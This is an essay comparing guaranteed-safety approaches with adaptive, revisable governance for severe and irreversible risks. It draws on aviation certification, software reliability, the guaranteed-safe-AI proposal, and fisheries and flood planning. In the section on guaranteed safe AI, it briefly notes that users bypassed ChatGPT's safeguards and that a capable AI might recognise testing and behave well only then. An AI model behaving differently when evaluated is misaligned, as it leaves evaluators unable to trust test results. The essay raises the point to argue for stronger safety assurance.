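# Guaranteed solutions and adaptive governance for severe, irreversible technological risks

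## The problem of harm that cannot be undone

Engineers, regulators and users make most technologies safe by trial and error, correcting faults that appear in use. A small number of technologies could do harm so large or so lasting that nobody would get the chance to correct the fault. Nuclear arsenals and engineered pathogens are the standard examples. Many researchers add advanced artificial intelligence, and burning fossil fuels poses a slower version of the same problem. Two schools of thought disagree about how to govern such technologies. One wants a solution that assures a safe outcome before anyone acts. The other thinks no such assurance is possible and wants societies to proceed in steps they can revise.

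### Why trial and error can fail

Trial and error has a good record. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of it and describes the usual course with air pollution, in which people put millions of dirty cars on the road before anyone started cleaning them up. In civil aviation, operators track the many failures that kill nobody, and fatal accidents have declined for decades. But Parson counts catching up later as success only if nature does not collapse, suddenly or permanently, in the meantime.

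Trial and error requires survivors with the means to change something. This condition is easy to overlook because the method has worked even though single errors have often been fatal. After an airliner crash kills everyone on board, for example, the manufacturer and accident investigators can still learn from it because they were somewhere else. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes the case in which there are no such survivors. It sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), and calls a risk "existential" when it is both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Such a risk can be addressed only through foresight and prevention, because nobody can wait to see what happens, limit the damage and learn from experience.

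The argument holds for the disaster itself, but people can also learn from lesser events. Bostrom concedes this in a footnote, noting that the impacts of smaller meteors help to estimate the chance of one that would destroy the species. He adds that most of the gravest risks have no precedent. Much of the dispute between the two schools is about how far near misses, models and laboratory tests can substitute for precedent. The difficulty also arises at smaller scales, since a genocide is terminal for the people it destroys, whatever the rest of humankind learns from it.

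### Severity, irreversibility and uncertainty

A harm can be severe, irreversible or uncertain without being the other two, though discussions of these risks often conflate them. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be extremely severe, but people know from history what one is like, and Bostrom classes it as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. Losing a wisdom tooth, an example from Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, is permanent but minor and entirely predictable. A town that tries a new bus timetable may not know whether it will shorten the queues, but at worst it faces a few weeks of annoyance before returning to the old one.

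Before the atomic bomb test of 1945, some people feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The risk combined uncertainty with a harm as severe and irreversible as any could be. Physicists now know that it could not have happened, but Bostrom still counts it as a real risk at the time because people must decide based on what they know when they decide. Further research removed the risk by removing the uncertainty. If it had instead shown that the atmosphere could ignite, more research would not have made the damage reversible.

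Sunstein, a legal scholar, proposed separate principles for irreversible and catastrophic harm in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Under these principles, regulators should pay to keep open the option of preventing irreversible harm later, and should take special precautions against the worst case when harm could be catastrophic. In the 2008 essay, Sunstein is more sceptical about irreversibility in the ordinary sense of the word, suggesting that it acts as "a kind of amplifier" of seriousness and that a permanent change that does little damage justifies no special effort. This seems right, and it narrows the subject to the hard cases, where the possible harm is severe and irreversible and there is real doubt about it.

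### Three ways of being irreversible

Harm is irreversible when nobody can undo it at any price, or not within a time that matters to those affected. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) adds the case in which people can partly restore what they had, but not enough. The literal sense of the word is too broad to be useful because it covers everything, even an afternoon of tennis, to use Sunstein's example. Most losses lie on a continuum of how much restoration would cost. People can restore a damaged area at considerable expense, and even a lost forest can return.

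Harms are irreversible for different reasons. In the case of an extinct species, the obstacle is physical. The same is true of some greenhouse gases, which stay in the atmosphere for centuries and are therefore effectively permanent for anyone now alive.

A technology is practically irreversible when people depend on it so heavily that withdrawing it would do too much damage. A country could physically scrap its cars next year, but nobody seriously proposes this because its people have chosen their homes and jobs, and its industries have made their plans, on the assumption that people can drive. Such dependence can become less of an obstacle. A substitute may appear, or a modification may remove most of the harm and leave the technology in place, as happened with much of the pollution from cars.

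Political irreversibility concerns power that nobody can take back. Bostrom contrasts a Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade, a horror from which humanity could recover, with permanent enslavement, which is terminal for those who suffer it. Money and engineering do little to reverse this kind of harm, because the people who would have to agree to the reversal gain from refusing it and may hold the means of stopping everyone else. The term "lock-in" covers both practical and political irreversibility. It refers to a condition in which people can no longer, in practice, change a choice, a technology or a distribution of power.

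Real cases combine several kinds of irreversibility. Climate change involves long-lived gases, an energy system that is expensive to replace, and interest groups that resist replacing it. The remedy can be irreversible as well. Sunstein points out that cutting fossil fuel use may increase reliance on nuclear power, which has lasting risks of its own, and that the capital spent on the change cannot be recovered. One therefore cannot assume that holding back keeps every option open.

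### The two approaches

The guaranteed-solution approach to a risk uses a design, proof, bound or prohibition to assure an acceptable outcome before anyone acts. A guarantee is a statement that harm is impossible, or less likely than a stated figure, under stated assumptions. It needs a specification, which defines precisely what behaviour or outcomes are acceptable. It usually also relies on a world model, which is a mathematical description of the surroundings.

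Guarantees take several forms, which rest on different assumptions. A mathematical proof can show that a machine will never leave the set of states that its specification allows, provided the world model is right. A probability bound shows that the probability of disaster is below some figure. Scientists have debated whether new particle colliders might destroy the Earth and whether certain experiments on microbes might start a catastrophe. In Parson's judgement, comparisons with better-known processes gave very weak bounds at best in these cases. A guarantee can also make the harm physically impossible by removing something it requires. Bostrom discusses tiny self-replicating robots that might escape and consume the living world, and suggests making them depend on a chemical that does not occur in the wild. A prohibition needs the least science because it stops the experiment from being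 performed, but it assumes that people will obey. Biologists worked under a moratorium in the 1970s while experts assessed the first experiments in recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms.

Adaptive governance manages a risk through provisional rules, monitoring and planned revision, so that people can correct mistakes. The idea has a long history in the management of fisheries, forests and rivers. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Making Good Use of Adaptive Management*, managers in these fields need to state the main uncertainties at the outset, decide in repeated rounds, monitor the results systematically and apply the lessons to the next round, with the aim of reducing uncertainty over time. *Evidence-First Regulation* describes a related approach in which regulators treat commitments as provisional and revise them using performance data.

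Adaptive governance has to meet four conditions. First, its rules must be provisional, with a date or an event that reopens them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), for instance, advises lawmakers to let regulators change the thresholds that decide which developers a rule covers, including both the figure and what it measures, such as computing power or number of users. Second, somebody must monitor the right things. Third, somebody must have the power to revise the rules, even against the wishes of those who profit from them. Fourth, revision must still be able to change the outcome. According to the guide to adaptive management, the method is inappropriate where a problem involves only one decision point, produces an irreversible outcome or rules out changing the decision later. Anyone who recommends adaptive governance for severe risks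 therefore has to show that the dangerous step can be broken into smaller, reversible ones.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known account of the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them and be able to change the technology. Collingridge thought that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, people can still change a technology but do not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. Later they know enough, but by then "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

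In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) sets out the dilemma of controlling technology as a formal argument. Either we try to control a technology by predicting its consequences, and fail because the predictions are unreliable, or we react to the consequences as they appear, and fail because the technology has become hard to change.

The rigidity has several sources. Technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. Parson observes that benefits tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while harms are delayed and diffuse, so a technology gains defenders before the people it harms know they have been harmed. Genus and Stirling draw three further obstacles from Collingridge's work. Competitors race to perfect the same design and stop exploring others. Experts and firms committed to a technology shield it from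 criticism. Large units, long lead times, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure may make a system cheap to run but very expensive to correct. Collingridge found these features in nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

Collingridge used the motor car as his example, arguing that in 1908 people could easily have altered its design and use, but nobody could foresee air pollution or lead in petrol. A House of Commons exchange that July supports the point about foresight, since members complained of dust, damaged road surfaces and speed, and none mentioned exhaust fumes (Hansard, 1908). But controlling the car was already less easy than Collingridge suggests. One member wanted to ban from public roads any vehicle capable of more than fifteen miles an hour. The minister, John Burns, declined because a royal commission had examined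 and rejected mechanical limits on speed. Another member assumed it was "impossible to do away with motor cars entirely". Smaller controls were working, however, and Burns had granted most of the sixty-nine applications he had received from local authorities for lower speed limits. A few minutes of debate cannot show how entrenched the car was, but they suggest that the early period in which a technology is fully open to change may be very short, and that a society can still control how people use a technology after it can no longer control whether they have it.

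The dilemma is only a tendency. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions its underlying assumptions about time, knowledge and power, and Parson considers the extreme version, that control is always futile, refuted by industrial democracies' success in limiting pollution and accidents. Croy objects that prediction comes in degrees. The electric car was in a sense new in 1990, but people could forecast its effects far better than they could forecast those of the car in 1908.

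*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a current version of this problem, an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. But if governments act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, because rules, like technologies, acquire defenders. Collingridge's summary leaves out this risk.

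Advocates of the guaranteed-solution approach respond to the dilemma by arguing that the early stage should last until somebody knows enough. Society would forgo the technology's benefits in the meantime, and some of the knowledge may never arrive that way, because the effects of a versatile technology depend on how millions of people use it. The approach also assumes a good deal of control at the outset, since someone has to make everybody wait. Parson attributes the control achieved over risky biological research largely to public funding and a small, closely connected community of researchers. Few commercial technologies have either.

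Adaptive governance assumes that knowledge will come late and aims to keep control until then. Collingridge favored this approach and advised making decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply. But staying in control costs money, and Croy asks how anyone could judge how much to spend on it. In 1908, nobody could have estimated the cost of a system for monitoring a kind of pollution that nobody expected. People need some foresight even to know which options are worth keeping open.

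Advocates of guaranteed solutions and advocates of adaptive governance disagree on five points. The first is option value, or whether doubt about an irreversible step is a reason to wait until someone can guarantee the outcome or to take small, reversible steps that yield information. The second is precaution, or whether scientific uncertainty obliges those who want to proceed to prove safety or only supports safeguards in proportion to the danger. Third, advocates of guarantees think a result derived from stated assumptions can be reliable enough to depend on even when failure would be irreversible, while their critics expect the assumptions to fail in just the cases that matter. Fourth, advocates of adaptation think institutions can notice a developing harm and act before it becomes irreversible, which their critics doubt for any technology that develops faster than legislatures can respond.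 Fifth, they disagree about who decides what risk is acceptable, and whether to settle this once in a specification written beforehand or let the people who bear the risk renegotiate it over time.

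## The case for assuring safety before acting

Some industries already follow the guaranteed-solution approach. Before a new type of aircraft can carry passengers, its manufacturer has to convince a regulator that a disastrous failure is so unlikely that it should never happen to any aircraft of that type. People who want the same assurance for more dangerous technologies build on the methods engineers developed for this purpose, so their work has the same weaknesses.

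### Setting a target

The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States, sets stricter limits on failures that would do more harm. Under its *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a failure that might seriously injure a few passengers should occur no more than about once in ten million flight hours. For a "catastrophic" failure, which would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft, the limit is about once in a billion hours.

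The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough calculation. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, which gave a limit of one in ten million hours for all such faults together. Checking every hazard against this total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft's systems could fail catastrophically in no more than a hundred ways and divided the limit equally among them, which allowed each failure once in a billion hours. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the figures because it considers the resulting safety record acceptable. A technology with no track record has no accident rate to start from, so somebody has to decide outright how much risk to accept.

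The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, whatever its probability. Designers must assume that any one component can fail on any flight, and show that the aircraft would survive. The FAA does not accept a calculation on its own. If experience indicates that a failure can happen, a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough to dismiss it.

### Redundancy and shared causes

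Designers usually meet the rule on single failures by adding backups, which can make a system far more reliable than its parts. If a part fails once in 1,000 uses and has an identical backup that fails independently, the chance that both fail on the same use is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

Engineers extend this reasoning to whole systems with fault trees. They start with the disaster and work backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it, then to the causes of each event. They multiply the probabilities of independent events that must all occur, and add the probabilities of rare events when any one of them would be enough. An assurance regime needs an institution that will act on unfavorable results. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, and this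 discouraged the agency from quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

Multiplying the parts' failure rates is valid only if the parts fail independently. Suppose each part fails once in 1,000 uses, and one in a hundred of those failures comes from something that disables both parts at once, such as a fire or a mistake in their common design. This shared cause disables the pair once in 100,000 uses. With independent failures included, the pair fails about eleven times in a million uses instead of once. A third part would cut the independent failures to about one in a billion uses, but it would barely help overall because the shared cause would still disable all three parts once in 100,000 uses.

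In July 1989, a single engine failure disabled all three of the separate hydraulic systems on United Airlines Flight 232. The pilots of the DC-10 could have controlled the aircraft if any one system had failed, but the lines of all three ran close together in the tail, where debris from a burst fan disk in the tail engine hit them. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas D-10* traces the burst to a defect in the titanium that dated from the disk's manufacture in the early 1970s. Inspectors had examined the disk six times in service. At the last inspection the resulting crack was probably about half an inch long, and investigators concluded that a proper inspection should have found it. The crew steered with the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached Sioux City, where 111 of the 296 people on board died in the crash landing.

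A safety expert quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Fear of Flying* said that design engineers expected all three hydraulic systems to fail "something like once every 300 years". But four years earlier, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 had lost all four of its hydraulic systems when a bulkhead ruptured. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission likewise considers common-cause failures a significant reason why safety systems in nuclear power plants are unavailable.

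Engineers can look for shared causes of failure. The FAA now expects manufacturers to examine what lies close together in each zone of the aircraft, what an outside event such as a bird strike or a burst tyre could damage, and which mistakes in design or maintenance could affect several systems. It also revised its advice on engine debris, partly because of the Sioux City crash. Aviation's guarantees have therefore improved through trial and error. If the first failure left no second chance, engineers would have to find the shared causes without earlier accidents to learn from.

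### Why testing is not enough

Testing the finished system can reveal failures that nobody predicted, but it takes far too long when the acceptable failure rate is very low.

If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs a failure-free run long enough that a system failing at rate λ would have only a 5% chance of completing it. Setting e^(−λt) to 0.05 gives λt ≈ 3. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) states the same rule for continuously running systems, where a bound of one failure in 10^x hours requires about 3 × 10^x hours without a failure. For the aviation target, this means three billion hours, or about 340,000 years for one unit. Running a thousand units side by side would still take about 340 years,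 and if any unit failed, the test would no longer support the bound at 95% confidence.

Even a test this long would support the bound only if the system met the same mix of situations in use as in the test and the testers noticed every failure. Ladkin describes developers who had tried to make sure their software did not depend on GPS, and who assured assessors that it did not. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

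In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli looked for shortcuts for quantifying software reliability. They first considered repairing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement, but the remaining bugs become ever rarer and take ever longer to find. For one program, they calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and that the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear.

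The other shortcut is redundancy in software. Separate teams write three versions of a program, and the system follows the majority. Suppose the program runs once a second and each version fails once in a million executions. If the failures are independent, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. But programmers may make the same mistakes. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and several versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict.

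Testing can also miss an important shared error. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and share an error that appears once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably not reveal the shared error. If the testers then concluded that the versions were independent, they would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of about 300.

Computers have since become much faster, so engineers can simulate far more operating time. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, welcome this but point out that the result then depends on whether the simulation and the program that checks the answers are correct. They think the requirements for some systems still exceed what anyone can demonstrate before use. In those cases, society can deploy the system with limited confidence, decide not to deploy it, or set a looser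 target and defend this openly as a political decision about acceptable risk.

The case for guarantees rests largely on the limits of testing. If testing cannot provide enough confidence that a system will avoid severe and irreversible harm, that confidence has to come from reasoning about how the system works. But the need for such reasoning does not show that it succeeds. Butler and Finelli note that experiments also cannot establish whether formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a program, produces systems reliable enough for such risks. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody tracks how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false.

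### Guaranteed safe AI

The fullest recent statement of the approach is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that advanced AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. The paper brings together several research programmes, including Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI, which Britain later funded.

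Regulators hold aircraft, nuclear power stations and medical devices to exceptionally rigorous standards. Advocates argue that AI systems may soon be at least as dangerous and should meet standards at least as strict. Above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should therefore bear the burden of proof and provide evidence that justifies high confidence in safety. Tests that find no problems would not be enough. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A more capable system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well only then. Wide use of AI also changes the world in which it operates, so the test conditions will not last.

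The proposal combines a mathematical specification and a world model with a verifier, which checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. One of the paper's examples is an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Its specification requires it to reject sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen or a toxin, and its world model relates molecular structures to disease. For each order, the system must show that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative bound. The world model makes it possible to restrict the consequences of the system's outputs, whereas without it one could only restrict the outputs themselves, for instance with a list of banned sequences.

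Definition 3.1 of the paper sets three criteria for a guaranteed safe system:

1. The specification expresses society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a bound on probability, that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
3. The world model covers all future effects of the system and its environment that bear on the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of including too much.

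The third criterion is the most demanding. An engineer can meet it for a valve, but meeting it for a system that talks to millions of people requires a model of how they might respond. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest specifying a range of possible human actions and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. This is sound in principle, but the wider the range, the fewer useful actions the verifier can approve.

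"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers on a scale from zero to ten, and only the top three levels provide strong guarantees. At level eight, the verifier tests the system and can calculate how much of the range of possible situations remains unchecked. Level nine provides a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero relative to the world model. Level ten adds a proof short enough for people to read. Ordinary testing and attempts to provoke bad behaviour rank much lower.

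Much of the case for feasibility rests on the fact that a mathematical proof can be very hard to find yet easy to check. A few hundred lines of code, which people can inspect, are enough to check a formal proof. Society could therefore use an AI system that it neither understands nor trusts, as long as the proof is valid. In 2024, proving even simple properties of software took a lot of specialist work. The paper proposed training AI systems only on mathematics and computer science and having them do most of this work.

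Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that a world model can include its own uncertainty. They show with a simple example how this uncertainty weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a million, this lower bound is 99.9% for a thousand steps but only about 37% for a million. A guarantee meant to last indefinitely would therefore need an almost perfect model.

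The paper therefore suggests approving a system for a limited period, watching for signs that the world model is wrong, and switching to a trustworthy backup if any appear. At the end of the period, the system would have to pass verification again or shut down. This proposal for guarantees includes monitoring and planned revision, which are the tools of adaptive governance. It still differs from adaptive governance because nobody may start until the first guarantee is in place.

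Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would itself show that accurate models are possible. This seems hasty, because causing one disaster requires an accurate model of only one route to it, whereas a guarantee has to cover every route. They further argue that any strategy for safe AI depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model merely makes them explicit. This is a good reply to anyone who offers a different kind of assurance, but it has less force against advocates of adaptive governance, who expect some of their assumptions to be wrong and plan to find out which.

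### What the bridges show

Dalrymple and colleagues cite figures for bridges to show what theory can achieve. About 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. A deeper theoretical understanding of civil engineering later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. If the two figures are comparable, the improvement is more than sixtyfold.

The comparison supports the claim that an engineering field can move from frequent to rare failure, and that theory helps. But the bridges collapsed before the theory was developed, so this is hardly an example of assuring safety before acting. The two percentages also don't show how much of the improvement came from theory and how much from better materials, inspection and maintenance. And a failure rate of 0.4% per decade, or one bridge in 250, is tolerable because a town can replace a bridge, but the same rate would be alarming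 for a disaster that nobody could recover from.

### Guarantees and politics

Even with a guarantee, someone must decide how safe is safe enough. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide, for example by setting a maximum yearly rate for harmful events of a given size. They argue that explicit specifications make democratic oversight easier, because regulators and the public can read and challenge them. At present, outsiders often cannot see how a company has trained and evaluated its system. Explicit assumptions help even people who doubt the proofs, though few citizens could check a specification written in formal logic without expert help.

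Proofs might also help rivals cooperate. Nuclear treaties have depended on each side being able to check that the others were not diverting nuclear activities to military use. A proof that anyone can check would let countries or companies confirm that a system meets an agreed specification without trusting its developer.

The paper also acknowledges that technical solutions are not sufficient unless people adopt them globally. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which came out of a conference of more than a hundred participants from eleven countries, calls technical solutions necessary but not sufficient for AI safety and recommends several layers of defence. Dalrymple and colleagues, who are leading advocates of proving safety, likewise present their approach as part of a portfolio that includes ordinary testing.

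### Prohibition

If nobody can guarantee that a technology is safe, a government can still assure safety by forbidding it. Prohibition is the limiting case of the approach, with a very simple specification that a certain act must not take place. It requires a model of people rather than of the technology, covering who could perform the act, what they would gain from it and whether anyone would notice, and inspectors serve as the verifier.

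The FAA's rule on single failures applies the same idea on a small scale. A manufacturer normally cannot avoid the rule by calculating that a part will almost never break, so the aircraft's safety does not depend on that calculation being right. Dalrymple and colleagues place the burden of proof on developers, which is also a prohibition, but one that ends when the developer produces the guarantee. If the guarantee cannot be obtained, the prohibition becomes permanent without anyone having decided that it should.

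Machines can enforce some prohibitions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. They think such devices may be feasible even if their more ambitious proposals are not. Safety would then depend on a claim about the hardware, which is easier to check than a guess about how people will behave, though the devices would not stop people who obtain different hardware.

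### What the case requires

The case for assuring safety before acting is strongest when the potential harm is severe and irreversible. For lesser harms, waiting for proof of safety can easily do more harm than the mistakes it would prevent. Even for the worst harms, the case depends on several other conditions.

Somebody must be able to produce the guarantee within a reasonable time. Otherwise, its advocates are in effect proposing a ban, and should defend that ban, including the loss of the technology's benefits. The specification and the world model must also be accurate enough that the chance of a mistake in them is not much larger than the small probability of harm they are supposed to establish.

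Waiting must itself be reasonably safe, so a rule for deciding when to act has to include the dangers of waiting as well as those of acting. One application proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues is an AI system that would design ways to stabilise the climate. The climate would go on changing while its developers worked on the guarantee, and some of that damage would be irreversible too.

Finally, the requirement must apply to everyone who could cause the harm. An airline that flies an uncertified aircraft endangers its own passengers and the people beneath it, but other airlines' certified aircraft remain as safe as before. With a pathogen or an AI system that could cause a global disaster, one developer who refuses to wait can endanger everyone, including the developers who waited.

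## The case for revisable rules and open options

Advocates of adaptive governance think that guaranteeing a solution requires knowledge people will not have in time. Since some decisions will be wrong whatever anyone does, they would rather keep the mistakes small and correctable.

### Decisions that are easy to correct

Collingridge based his advice on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that people can discover they are wrong but can never prove they are right. According to Croy, Collingridge concluded that nobody can justify an early decision about a technology by weighing the probabilities of its outcomes, because at that stage people cannot list the outcomes.

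This is why he recommended decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply. He equated this with choosing systems that are easy to control and keeping future options open. A good choice should also be insensitive to error, which Genus and Stirling explain to mean that a wrong choice costs little more than the right one would have.

Suppose an electricity company expects demand to double and can build either one large power station or ten small ones. The large station would produce cheaper electricity, but if demand stays flat, the company will have wasted most of its investment. With small stations, it could stop after two. Building the large station may also make the mistake harder to detect. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in which planners build too much for fear of shortages, consumers get used to plentiful electricity, and the resulting growth in demand seems to confirm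 the forecast.

People can find out a technology's lead time, unit size and capital cost without knowing what harm it will do. The advice is therefore a plausible answer to the dilemma of control, because it uses knowledge people have early on. Croy objects that maximising the number of options makes no sense, since every decision closes some and opens others, and that picking out the good ones takes the foresight Collingridge ruled out. Croy would have developers pursue several designs at once, including some that are easy to correct. The objection is good in general, but it is much weaker when the possible harm is severe and irreversible, because nobody needs a detailed forecast to know that the option of stopping is worth having.

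### Safety from trial and error

Collingridge wanted to limit the damage from mistakes. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky went further in *Searching for Safety* (1988), arguing that people become safer by making mistakes. If they may act only when they already know the result, they can hardly act at all. If new things become more expensive to try, people will try fewer of them and keep living with the hazards of the old ones. When a country refuses a vaccine until somebody proves it harmless, people keep dying of the disease, and those deaths are easy to overlook because nobody counts them as harm done by the vaccine.

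Wildavsky called the attempt to prevent harm "anticipation", and the ability to cope with harm once it occurs "resilience". Anticipation protects people only against the dangers they have thought of. Money, skills and experience also help with unforeseen dangers, and people acquire much of all three through trial and error. In *Risk and Culture*, an earlier book with the anthropologist Mary Douglas, Wildavsky also argued that suppressing a risk in one place often moves it to another, where people may be less used to it.

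This is a strong argument about technology as a whole. Most new technologies are not disastrous, and a society that had demanded proof that each one was safe would be poorer and probably less safe. But the argument depends on adding up gains and losses over many trials, so it works only if no single loss prevents further trials.

Ecologists developed a method for learning from mistakes, called adaptive management. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, trace the underlying idea to the philosopher John Dewey, who argued in 1927 that governments should treat policies as experiments, and count the ecologist C. S. Holling's 1978 work on adaptive management among its early applications. Adaptive managers choose actions partly for what they will learn from them. Suppose a fishery manager does not know whether a stock can bear a larger catch. If the manager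 raises the limit everywhere and the stock falls, the cause could be the fishing or a warm summer. Raising the limit in only one of two similar bays, then comparing them, would help the manager separate the effect of fishing from that of the weather.

Rules are also experiments, because the people they bind react to them. Paz (2025) applies this to artificial intelligence in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*. When the law places heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, companies have a reason to split up or rename a system so that it falls outside the category, or to pass the risk on to their customers. The harm then moves to where regulators are not looking. Paz wants regulators to simulate a rule's effects beforehand, monitor its actual effects and revise it.

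Fisher and Sandberg (2022), in *A safe governance space for humanity*, make a similar point about global catastrophic risks in general. They call governance "fallible", because the world is too complicated for those who govern it to understand, and "reflexive", because governing changes the world and those changes affect the governors in turn. This is a serious difficulty for guarantees, since a world model that covered all the relevant effects would have to include how people will respond to the guarantee itself.

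Both papers also raise problems for adaptive governance. Paz acknowledges that some developments are irreversible and that small adjustments cannot undo them. Fisher and Sandberg expect complex systems to change dramatically with little or no warning, but a government that relies on revising its rules needs warning.

### Rules that people will follow

Adaptive management is a way for managers to learn, but they also need other people to cooperate. In *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003) use "adaptive governance" for this wider task, which includes settling conflicts between people with different values, interests and power. They were responding to the biologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 claim that people sharing a resource would ruin it unless a government or a private owner took control. Researchers have since documented hundreds of communities that maintained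 shared resources for long periods under their own rules, along with many that failed.

Two fisheries in Maine show why it matters who makes the rules. The authorities based their rules for inshore groundfish, such as cod, on models that the fishers did not believe. Many fishers ignored the rules, and the fishery declined. Lobster fishers' own institutions strongly influenced the state's rules, and nearly everyone complied. Dietz and colleagues think this probably saved the lobster fishery, though they do not credit the rules with the sharp rise in catches after 1986.

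From many such cases they conclude that shared resources are easier to govern when:

- people can monitor the resource and its use cheaply;
- the resource, its users, the technology and economic conditions change at a moderate pace;
- users meet often and have close social ties;
- they can keep outsiders away at low cost;
- they support monitoring and enforcement.

Few places meet all five conditions, and dangerous new technologies meet hardly any of them. Inspectors cannot watch every laboratory or data centre as cheaply as villagers can count the cows on a common. AI is also changing much faster than the moderate pace the conditions require.

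Dietz and colleagues say that where conditions are less than ideal, institutions must compensate by supplying trustworthy information, dealing with conflict, getting people to obey the rules, providing the necessary equipment and organisation, and being ready to change. They suggest mild penalties for a first offence and heavier ones for repeat offences. They also favour several overlapping layers of rules, partly because many kinds of rule are harder to evade than one.

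The collapse of Canada's northern cod shows that revisable rules can fail when the information behind them is wrong. After the stock nearly collapsed, Canada took exclusive control of the waters within 200 miles of its coast in 1977. During the 1980s its scientists believed that the stock was recovering, so the government set generous catch limits, licensed more fishers and subsidised new boats. The scientists had treated several distinct populations as one and relied on catches from offshore. Inshore fishers, who were catching smaller and smaller fish, doubted the estimates, but the government kept relying on them until the stock collapsed and it had to stop all fishing for northern cod. Canada had revised its rules, as adaptive governance recommends, but it loosened them when it should have tightened them, and the new boats and licences made that harder to reverse.

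The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, was a larger success. Before it, atmospheric concentrations of ozone-depleting chemicals were rising faster than those of carbon dioxide. By the early 1990s the rise had slowed, and concentrations then levelled off. So revisable rules can work globally, at least for a few identifiable chemicals whose concentrations anyone can measure.

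Dietz and colleagues think fixed rules are likely to fail because they rely too much on current knowledge. They want institutions to allow for change, but also to guard against improbable disasters rather than wait to see what happens. They accept that this may look wasteful in the short run.

### Preparing the next step in advance

Revising a plan could simply mean improvising whenever something goes wrong. Haasnoot and colleagues developed a method for working out the revisions beforehand. Leaving out some refinements, it goes as follows:

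1. Planners define success, identify where present policy might fall short under different futures, and list the actions that could help.
2. For each action, they find the conditions under which it would no longer be good enough, its "tipping point". They then estimate when those conditions might arrive, which gives the action a "sell-by date". A rough date is enough, such as fifty years from now, but possibly forty or sixty.
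3. They join the actions into pathways. When one action reaches its tipping point, the plan shows which others are still available, much as a metro map shows where passengers can change trains. It also shows which early choices lead to dead ends.
4. They choose signposts, the things they will measure, and set a trigger for each one.
5. They prepare the next action early enough for it to be ready when needed, and protect the options they may want later.

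London's flood defences follow a 2012 plan of this kind. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* sets out seven options for the end of the century, including improvements to the existing barrier and new barriers downstream. As the sea rises, the barrier will have to close more often, leaving engineers too little time to maintain it. The agency expects the barrier to stop giving the required protection against storm tides by about 2070. The chosen option will take many years to design and build, so the agency intends to decide by 2040. Until then it needs rights to the land for every option, including those it will never use. Whether this is worth the money depends partly on the value of what the agency will learn by waiting, which economists call quasi-option value.

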